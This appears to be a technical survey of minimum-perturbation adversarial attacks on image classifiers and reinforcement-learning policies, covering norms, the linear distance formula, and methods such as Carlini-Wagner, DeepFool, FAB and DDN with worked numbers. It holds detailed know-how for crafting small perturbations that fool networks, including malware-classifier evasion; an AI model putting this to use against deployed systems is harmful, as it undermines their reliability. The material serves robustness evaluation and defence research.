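# Minimum-Perturbation Adversarial Attacks and What They Show About Trained Policies

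## Background: networks that decide, and the size of a change

A minimum-perturbation adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a trained neural network give a different answer. Researchers developed these attacks for image classifiers, where the answer is a label. They also work on policies, which are networks that map an agent's observations to its actions. The size of the smallest change then measures how far the current observation is from the nearest one on which the policy would act differently.

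That distance matters for safety because a driving policy that brakes on one camera image and accelerates on a nearly identical one is hard to trust. But the distance alone doesn't show whether a policy is safe. A different action can be just as good as the original, and a worse one can lose a few points without causing an accident.

### Scores, decisions and policies

A classifier takes an input x, a vector of n numbers such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. If the classifier labels one image "3" and another "7", somewhere on the path between them the top two scores tie and the output switches. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where this happens.

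Reinforcement learning trains a policy for an agent that acts in an environment over many steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The action gap is the difference in action value between the best action and another action in the same state.

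The observation is the part of the situation that reaches the network, and it is often less than the full state. One frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so designers of game-playing networks feed in the last four frames together, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models an adversary that alters only the observation, while the environment continues from the true state. In Pong, this adversary could change the image of the ball without moving the ball itself.

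The deep Q-network, or DQN, of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) is close to a classifier whose classes are joystick moves. It takes four stacked game frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated value for every available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Unlike a classifier's scores, these values estimate returns, so the difference between two of them is an estimated action gap. The gap is not in game points, because DQN's training counts every positive reward as +1 and every negative one as −1, whatever its size in the game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is not the same as optimising the original score. Other training methods produce networks that output a probability for each action. For these networks, the most probable action takes the place of the top class, and the geometry is the same.

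### Four measures of size

Write the change to the input as a vector δ, so that the network receives x + δ. The literature measures δ in four main ways. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed entries, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4) they come to 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but everyone calls it one.)

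The choice of norm determines what counts as small. A perturbation with a tiny ℓ∞ norm can change every pixel and remain invisible, while one with an ℓ0 norm of 3 might turn three black pixels white, which is easy to see. None of the four norms measures how likely a change is to occur in ordinary use.

### Two problems

The minimum-perturbation problem asks for the smallest change that alters the answer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state it for all four norms. With the network's own answer as the reference, it reads:

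minimise ‖δ‖ subject to answer(x + δ) ≠ answer(x), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The range condition keeps the altered image a valid image. The fixed-budget problem swaps the objective and the constraint. Someone chooses a limit ε beforehand, along with a measure of damage J, such as the network's training loss, and then solves:

maximise J(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

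Most work on adversarial attacks against policies uses a fixed budget. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the attacker may move each observation anywhere within a distance ε of the true one, typically measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

The exact minimum distance at x determines whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. If the distance is 0.02, no smaller perturbation changes the answer, but some perturbation slightly larger than 0.02 does. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks because one run gives a classifier's accuracy at every ε. A fixed-budget attack covers only a single ε, but it also measures how much worse the output can get beyond the decision boundary, which the minimum distance does not.

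*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) argues that a real attacker should aim beyond the decision boundary, because a defender can defeat an input that only just crosses it by slightly moving the decision threshold. The paper's attacker therefore pushes as far past the boundary as the budget allows. This is sound advice for a malware author, but someone who wants to know how stable a decision is needs to find the point where the input crosses the boundary.

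Neither problem has a general closed-form solution for a deep network, and a search can get stuck at a local optimum. A successful search gives an upper bound on the minimum. If some δ of size 0.05 changes the answer, the true minimum is at most 0.05, and it may be far smaller.

### The linear case, worked in full

When the scores are linear functions of the input, the minimum-perturbation problem has an exact solution, and most search methods for deep networks use it.

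With two options, let g be the top option's lead over the other at x, and let w be the gradient of that lead, the vector of its rates of change with respect to each input entry. After the perturbation, the lead is g + w·δ. The answer is about to switch when the lead reaches zero, so δ must satisfy w·δ = −g.

How small can such a δ be? Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖. Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Closing a lead of g therefore takes a perturbation of size at least g/‖w‖∗. Some δ always attains that size, so

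distance to the boundary = g / ‖w‖∗.

The formula is older than the study of adversarial attacks. *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) uses it for the distance from a point to a plane, and traces its first explicit use in linear classification to *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997).

With g = 1 and w = (3, −4), the numbers are:

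| Norm on δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute entry, 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, 0.25) |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute entries, 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−0.143, 0.143) |

Each δ in the table reduces the lead to exactly zero. Under ℓ1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm whichever entry it is applied to, so all of the change goes to the entry with the largest weight. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so every entry can move by that full amount without increasing the norm, each in the direction that shrinks the lead. The ℓ2 solution changes each entry in proportion to its weight.

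With more than two options, the same calculation applies to each rival, and the smallest result is the minimum distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give this rule for linear classifiers in *DeepFool* and build their search method for deep networks on it. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. In ℓ2, a rival that trails by 0.1 with a gradient of length 0.5 is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 0.4 with a gradient of length 8 is 0.05 away.

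Adversarial perturbations can be so small because tiny changes to many pixels add up, an effect that two-dimensional examples don't show. An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels. If every weight has size 0.01 and the lead is g = 0.1, changing one pixel from black to white shifts the lead by only 0.01, a tenth of what a switch requires. But the absolute weights sum to 70.56, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1/70.56, or about 0.0014. Grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039, so the answer switches when every pixel moves by roughly a third of one grey level. The Euclidean length of w is 0.84, so the ℓ2 distance is about 0.12.

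Each pixel contributes about 0.000014 to the change in the lead, but all 7,056 contributions have the same sign. If the signs were random, most would cancel, and the typical shift would be smaller by a factor of √7056 = 84. The classifier would therefore appear stable in a test with random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They tested this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

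Deep networks are not linear, so for them the formula gives only an estimate, based on the gradient at one point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart through networks made of many linear pieces. The line crossed many of these pieces, significantly more than lines in random directions did. The gradient at the starting image can therefore be a poor guide to where the boundary lies, so practical searches recompute the gradient as they move.

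### Where the field came from

The minimum-perturbation problem first appeared in work on spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) defined the "minimal adversarial cost" of a filter as the lowest cost of any message it lets through, where each change from the spammer's preferred message adds to the cost. They showed that, for a linear filter with continuous features, the spammer should change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. This is the ℓ1 row of the table, with the change to each entry weighted by its cost.

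In 2013, Biggio's group attacked neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers. Their main test was the detection of malicious PDF files from keyword counts, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, and the attack repeatedly raised the count with the largest weight until it hit a cap. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, in an early case of a weak attack making a network look robust. The group found that the networks' scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack. Adding a term that pulled the altered file towards legitimate ones let the attack make progress.

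In the same period, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the effect in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the minimum-perturbation problem as finding the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label. For one small digit classifier, perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, about 1.6 in ℓ2, reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

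In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied such attacks to policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using agents trained by three different algorithms on four Atari games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which applies the linear ℓ∞ solution once, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the gradient. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. This change is less than half a grey level, so rounding the image to 8 bits erases it. An attacker who can only alter the stored image could not make such a change, so the result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a practical threat. When Huang and colleagues limited the ℓ1 norm instead, the best perturbation for one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

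Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently found similar results on Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected their agent, while gradient-based perturbations harmed its performance at far lower levels. They also mapped the decision boundary around a single frame, with one axis along the adversarial perturbation, the other along a random direction perpendicular to it, and colour showing the policy's most common action at each point. The map was a patchwork, and it remained one after they merged actions with identical effects, reducing Pong's six actions to "up", "down" and "do nothing".

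Both groups chose ε in advance. They measured how much return an agent loses at a given ε, but not the smallest change to each frame that would have altered the agent's action.

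## Penalty methods: trading size against success

A penalty method follows gradients to minimise the size of δ plus a penalty that stays large until the network's answer changes. Both the first minimum-perturbation attack on deep image classifiers and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was the standard by 2017, worked this way.

### Why the exact problem is hard

For a linear model, the boundary between two answers is flat, and a formula gives the distance to it. A deep network's boundary can bend and enclose separate pockets. The inputs that receive a different answer then form a non-convex set, meaning that a straight line between two of them can pass through inputs that receive the original answer. A search can therefore stop at the nearest point of one pocket when another pocket is closer.

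The constraint also provides no useful gradient for the search, because the output is a label. The label stays constant under small changes to the input until it jumps at a decision boundary, so its derivative is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Each unit is either on or off, and for any one pattern the network is linear and the problem is easy. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an exact solver for such networks and reports that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. One such property is that no perturbation smaller than ε changes the network's answer. Knowing the minimum distance would tell us whether this holds for every ε, so computing it is at least as hard. The attacks in this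 section look for a good upper bound instead of the exact minimum.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with the network's training loss for a chosen label l. The loss changes smoothly and falls as the network assigns l a higher probability. Their problem was:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

They solved it with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. They used a line search to repeat the optimisation for different values of c. Since c multiplies the perturbation's size, a larger c favours a smaller perturbation, and the best choice is the largest c that still produces the label l. (The paper specifies the smallest, which appears to be a slip.) This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a deep network's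 loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

The method worked well enough to make AlexNet, a large photograph classifier, label a series of unrelated images as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two grey levels. But Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on adversarial examples was impractical at the time because each one needed its own computationally intensive optimisation.

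### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A training method called defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a stronger search and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. They kept the penalty but moved the weight c to the other term:

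minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

The loss f uses the network's raw scores. For a target class t, take the highest score among the other classes and subtract the score of t. This is the lead that t has to overcome, and

f = max(lead, −κ).

The loss falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest other score, and it stays constant once t leads by κ, the confidence margin. With κ = 0, the loss gives no reward for going beyond the boundary, as measuring minimum distance requires. A larger κ produces a larger perturbation and a more confident misclassification, which helps an attacker who builds the perturbation on one network and uses it against another.

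Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 attacks against a classifier of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With random target labels, attacks using this loss always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 perturbation size of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also always succeeded, but their average perturbation size was 4.35. Three losses built directly on the output probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

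This happens because of the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's score rises almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly flat. The gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. The search therefore needs a c of around a million to make any progress from the start. But once the gradient grows, such a large c makes the size term negligible, and the search takes the steepest route to a new label, however long it is.

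Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat spots, because a pixel that has gone far past the limit no longer affects the loss. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

and optimised over u, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid.

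The substitution slows changes to very dark and very bright pixels. A pixel with value p moves at a rate of 2p(1 − p) per unit of u, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 at p = 0.01. A pure black pixel would require an infinite u, so implementations shrink the range slightly. In the comparison on digits, clipping after each step did marginally better on average than tanh (3.41 against 3.47), so the change of variable mattered much less than the choice of loss.

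The perturbations were often so small that rounding to 8-bit pixel values could undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded each result and, if the attack then failed, adjusted one pixel at a time until it worked again. They counted only valid images as successes.

### Searching for c

If c is too small, the search can minimize the objective by leaving the answer unchanged. If c is too large, the search overshoots the boundary. Carlini and Wagner used a modified binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks, tracks a lower limit for c, a flag for doubling it, and the smallest successful perturbation so far. A simple version doubles c until a round succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest that worked.

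The linear example from the background section shows what happens. The lead is g = 1, its gradient is w = (3, −4), and the true ℓ2 distance is 0.2. Both pixels start at mid-grey, so the range limits play no part, and κ is 0. Each round minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(1 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0).

While the lead is positive, the minimum is at δ = −cw/2. Starting from c = 0.05, the search goes as follows:

| Round | c | Best δ | Size | Remaining lead | Result |
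|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | (−0.075, 0.1) | 0.125 | 0.375 | Fails, so double c |
| 2 | 0.1 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | 0 | Succeeds, so try the midpoint with 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.075 | (−0.1125, 0.15) | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | Fails, so try the midpoint with 0.1 |

Round 4 would use c = 0.0875 and return the same δ as round 2, because every c above the threshold 2g/‖w‖₂² = 0.08 has the same minimum, which lies exactly on the boundary.

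A small c is preferable because a large one can make gradient descent overshoot the boundary. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the first step goes to (−0.3, 0.4), two and a half times as far as necessary. The penalty is then zero, and the size term shrinks δ by 2% per step, to a length of 0.2014 after 45 more steps. The overshoot does little harm here because the boundary is flat, but in a deep network, a first step that long can end up in a different pocket, whose nearest point may be much farther away than the true minimum. With c = 0.1, descent approaches the boundary in about 80 small steps, with both terms acting on δ throughout.

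The formula for the threshold also explains why no single c suits every network. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any answer or distance, but it lowers the threshold from 0.08 to 0.0008. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions that fixing c makes the attack faster, but with the original scores, an attack with c fixed at 0.05 would never succeed.

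Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for each image and target. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

### Sparser changes: the elastic-net attack

The ℓ2 attack tends to spread small changes over many pixels. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an ℓ1 term to favour changes to fewer of them:

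minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

Statisticians call this combination of norms an elastic net. With β = 0 it is the Carlini-Wagner problem. In the linear example, raising β moves the solution from the ℓ2 answer to the ℓ1 answer:

| β | Smallest δ on the boundary | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | (−0.08, 0.19) | 0.27 | 0.206 |
| 1.5 or more | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

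The ℓ1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. When Chen and colleagues kept the tanh substitution and raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average ℓ1 size fell only from 22.5 to 22.3. They therefore replaced tanh with a shrinkage step. After each gradient step on the smooth terms, the algorithm sets every pixel change of β or less to zero, moves every larger change towards zero by β, and clips the pixels to their valid range. The same increase in β then reduced the average ℓ1 size from 22.6 to 13.6.

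The gain was largest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the Carlini-Wagner attack had an average ℓ1 size of 232 and an ℓ2 size of 0.7. The elastic-net attack, set to keep the successful perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 size, reduced the ℓ1 average to 41 but raised the ℓ2 average to 1.6. Both attacks always succeeded, so both results are valid distances to the same boundary, measured at different points. The elastic-net attack still restarts for each value of c, nine times in these experiments.

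### Adjusting the weight during the run

Most of the computation in these attacks goes into solving the problem again for every value of the weight c. Two later methods instead change the weight at every step of a single run.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, call theirs ALMA. It adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation in which the penalty has a multiplier μ, which serves as the weight, and a parameter ρ that sets how sharply the penalty rises. The textbook version solves an inner problem almost to completion before each update of μ. ALMA updates μ and δ together:

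1. Compute the original class's lead over its best rival, and divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Call the result d. It is positive until the answer changes, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it.
2. Take the slope of the penalty at d as a new estimate of the multiplier.
3. Set μ to a weighted average of its old value and the new estimate.
4. Take a gradient step on the size of δ plus the penalty.

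With μ = ρ = 1 and d = 0.5, the slope of ALMA's penalty function is 2.125. If the new μ is a weighted average of 90% the old value and 10% this slope, μ rises to about 1.11 and the next step pushes harder towards a new answer. With d = −0.5, when the answer has already changed, the slope is 0.44, so μ falls to about 0.94 and the size term gains influence. Without the averaging, μ spiked repeatedly. On one digit image, the final perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it.

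If ten steps pass without a clear improvement in d, and the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2. This helps it find one, though usually with a larger perturbation. ALMA requires only a gradient from the size measure, so Rony and colleagues could also apply it to measures of perceived colour difference.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes its search as a game between two players. One changes δ to reduce a weighted sum of its size and a smooth loss. The other sets the weights based only on whether the network's actual answer has changed, raising the weight on the loss if it hasn't and the weight on size if it has. The search therefore moves back and forth around the decision boundary and keeps the smallest successful δ it finds.

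The word "proximal" in the full name, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, refers to how the attack handles norms with kinks or jumps. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operation, which reduces the chosen norm without moving δ far. For ℓ1, this operation is the shrinkage step of the elastic-net attack. For ℓ∞, it lowers the largest changes to a common ceiling, and for ℓ0, it sets changes below a threshold to zero. A simpler version, PDGD, uses only ordinary gradient steps.

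### Where the searches fall short

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with the Carlini-Wagner attack on four MNIST classifiers. Two of them had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs so that its output resists them. A fourth, CROWN-IBP, came from a method designed to make robustness provable. The entries are median ℓ2 sizes:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
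|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.59 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 3.32 | 2.28 | 1.55 |
| CROWN-IBP | none (2.6% success) | none (2.6% success) | 1.26 |

On the ordinary network, the older attack was slow but nearly as good. On the network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, its typical distance after 9,000 steps was more than twice what ALMA found. On CROWN-IBP, it failed on 97% of images, and running ten times as many steps made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem was unhelpful gradients rather than too little computation. ALMA succeeded on every CROWN-IBP image, but its median distance was still larger than necessary. DDN, which adjusts the size of δ directly, reached a lower median of 0.97 while succeeding on slightly fewer images.

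Matyasko and Chau found the same pattern in their own comparison. On an ordinary digit classifier, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 1.01 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.98 for their attack. On a classifier with ℓ∞ adversarial training, the averages were 2.08 and 1.06. When they used ten random starting points instead of a hundred, their attack's average on that classifier was 1.11. With ten starting points, their attack took an average of 122 seconds for 1,000 digits, compared with 3,758 seconds for Carlini-Wagner.

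A search with a hundred random starts still does better than one with ten, so local minima remain a problem. Carlini and Wagner suggested restarting from random points around the original image, no farther from it than the best adversarial example found so far. More restarts make the search less likely to miss a closer crossing, but they can't rule it out.

Step size is another weakness. Matyasko and Chau tried three learning rates, from 0.01 to 1, for each network and kept the best. Rony and colleagues scaled the first step for each image so that it moved δ by a set distance, such as 0.1 in ℓ2. Choosing that distance still requires knowing roughly how large the final perturbation will be.

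Although it requires a lot of computation, the Carlini-Wagner attack became the usual reference for ℓ2 distances, and in 2021 Matyasko and Chau still described it as the recommended one. Much research on policies also kept using it. If policies behave like these classifiers, then for agents with ordinary training, the distances it finds should be close to those found by newer attacks, but for agents trained to resist perturbations, they could be far too large. A comparison between the two kinds of agent would then exaggerate the benefit of robust training.

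Evaluations of classifiers have since moved to other attacks. The July 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues uses seven minimum-norm solvers, including ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. For ℓ2, its automatic selection procedure chose ALMA and PDGD at every computing budget.

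## Boundary projection and adaptive radius: faster searches for the nearest crossing

Penalty methods use most of their gradient computations to find the weight that best balances perturbation size against attack success. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found that the best weight for the Carlini-Wagner attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across one set of handwritten digits, a factor of about 65,000 (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018).

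Two kinds of search avoid the weight. Boundary-projection methods approximate the network as linear around the current point and step to where that approximation puts the decision boundary. Adaptive-radius methods cap the size of δ at every step, lowering the cap after a success and raising it after a failure. Both need gradients, but a slower search can follow the boundary using only the network's final decision.

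### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest face

DeepFool takes an input and a network with computable gradients, and applies the exact solution for linear models repeatedly. Each iteration has three steps:

1. For every rival class, compute the original class's lead and the gradient of the rival's score minus the original's.
2. Divide each lead by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to that rival's boundary.
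3. Move by the shortest route to the nearest of these boundaries.

In the linear approximation, the region where the answer stays the same is a polyhedron, and step 3 moves to its nearest face. The iterations end when the answer changes. They often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, where two scores tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across.

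Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a network that scores classes A, B and C at 2.0, 1.6 and 1.0:

| Rival | A's lead | Gradient of rival minus A | Length of gradient | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.2 |

C has the lowest score but the nearest boundary. The step is the lead divided by the gradient's squared length, times the gradient: (1.0/25) × (3, 4) = (0.12, 0.16). In a linear network, this step would make A and C tie, and the extra 2% would change the answer to C.

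In a deep network, the gradient may change between steps. Suppose A still leads C by 0.56 at the new point, where the gradient is (2, 0). The second step adds 0.28 to the first pixel, making the total perturbation (0.40, 0.16), with length 0.431. The boundary here is the vertical line where the first pixel has changed by 0.40, so (0.40, 0) would also have reached it, with length only 0.40. DeepFool added 0.16 to the second pixel because of a gradient that no longer applies, and none of its later steps removes the excess. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

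Its advantage is speed. In their tests, it usually needed fewer than three iterations. On one digit classifier, it took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with over 4 seconds for the L-BFGS attack, and its perturbations were slightly smaller. Each iteration needs a gradient for every class, which takes little computation for the six actions of Pong but much more for 1,000 kinds of photograph. The implementation in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* therefore lets the user limit the number of classes. The attack also cannot target a chosen class.

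Later tests showed that DeepFool's distances can be far too large. In the experiments of Rony and colleagues, DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images for an ordinary digit classifier. For a digit classifier with adversarial training, its median ℓ2 distance was 5.29, while the Carlini-Wagner attack found 2.11. This network's accuracy against perturbations of size 1.5 appeared to be 93% when tested with DeepFool alone, but was 67% based on the best result from three attacks.

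DeepFool did much better on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where its median perturbation was 0.27, compared with 0.40 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. It gives a reasonable quick estimate for an ordinarily trained network, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a defence works.

### FAB: a pull towards the original input

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linear approximation and corrected its drift. At each iteration, their attack, FAB, projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original image's projection is

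α = min(d₁/(d₁ + d₀), α_max),

where d₁ is the distance from the current point to the estimated boundary, d₀ is the distance from the original image, and α_max is usually 0.1. The cap keeps the search close to the current point, because that is where the attack computed the gradient and where the linear estimate is most reliable.

In the example, the two projections after the first step are (0.40, 0.16) and (0.40, 0), written as changes from the original image. The distances are 0.28 and 0.40, so the weight would be 0.41, but the cap reduces it to 0.1. FAB moves to (0.40, 0.144), plus a small extrapolation to cross the boundary.

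Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. If the boundary stays straight, each further iteration in the example multiplies the unnecessary change to the second pixel by about 0.82. After ten more iterations, the perturbation is about (0.40, 0.019), with a length of 0.4005.

FAB also handles the pixel range better. DeepFool computes its step as if pixels could take any value and then clips them, so the step can fall short of the boundary. In the earlier linear model, with a lead of 1 and a gradient of (3, −4), DeepFool's step before clipping is (−0.12, 0.16). If the second pixel starts at 0.95, this step would raise it to 1.11. Clipping reduces the step to (−0.12, 0.05), which leaves 0.44 of the lead. FAB instead finds the nearest point that is both on the boundary and within the range, which takes a step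 of (−0.267, 0.05). The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels.

At the end, FAB uses three extra forward passes to search the line between the original image and the best adversarial example for a closer crossing. It returns the smallest successful perturbation. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations plus the final search take 303 passes. Random restarts begin half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far.

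Croce and Hein compared attacks on six classifiers of digits and small photographs, at five perturbation budgets each. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For ℓ2 perturbations, the average was 35.6% with FAB, 45.1% with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 56.1% with DeepFool. With 10 restarts instead of 100, FAB's average rose only to 36.4%, and the attack processed 1,000 digits in 161 seconds, compared with 944 seconds for Carlini-Wagner.

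FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it, because the lead and its gradient grow by the same factor. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack that repeats small gradient steps and moves δ back within the limit after each one. Against one proposed defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy, while FAB left it with 0.3%. The defence had mostly made the scores so large that the gradient of PGD's loss vanished. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million and used a larger step size, PGD reduced the accuracy to 2.5%.

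Other attacks sometimes beat FAB. In one ℓ∞ test, FAB left robust accuracy 17 percentage points higher than the best attack did, even with 100 restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Like DeepFool, FAB needs gradients for all classes, so its time and memory use grow with the number of classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that targets one high-scoring class at a time.

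### Choosing which class to aim at

An attack that aims at one class at a time must choose which classes to try. Many attacks pick those with the highest scores. In the three-class example, that would mean trying B, which is four times as far away as C. DeepFool and FAB instead rank the classes at every iteration by lead divided by gradient length.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same rule only once, at the original image. They describe the lead as the distance to cover and the length of the gradient as the speed. MALT divides the lead by the length of the gradient for each of the 100 highest-scoring classes, then runs a fixed-budget attack targeting each of the nine with the smallest ratios. In two of their examples, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

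MALT's ranking takes 100 backward passes, and its nine attacks take another 1,800 passes. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, takes 9,727. In the experiments, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on some where AutoAttack failed.

A ranking from a single gradient works only if the network is close enough to linear between the image and the boundary. Melamed and colleagues proved a form of this, but only for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and for perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Real image classifiers are much deeper, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The rule also relies less on the gradient than DeepFool does, because the estimated distances can all be wrong as long as their order is roughly right.

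### DDN: a radius that shrinks and grows

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), uses the gradient only to choose the direction of δ. A separate rule sets its ℓ2 length. Starting with δ = 0 and a radius of 1, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to the current step size, and add it to δ.
2. If the previous image was already misclassified, multiply the radius by 0.95. Otherwise, multiply it by 1.05.
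3. Rescale δ so that its length equals the radius, then clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to 8-bit values.

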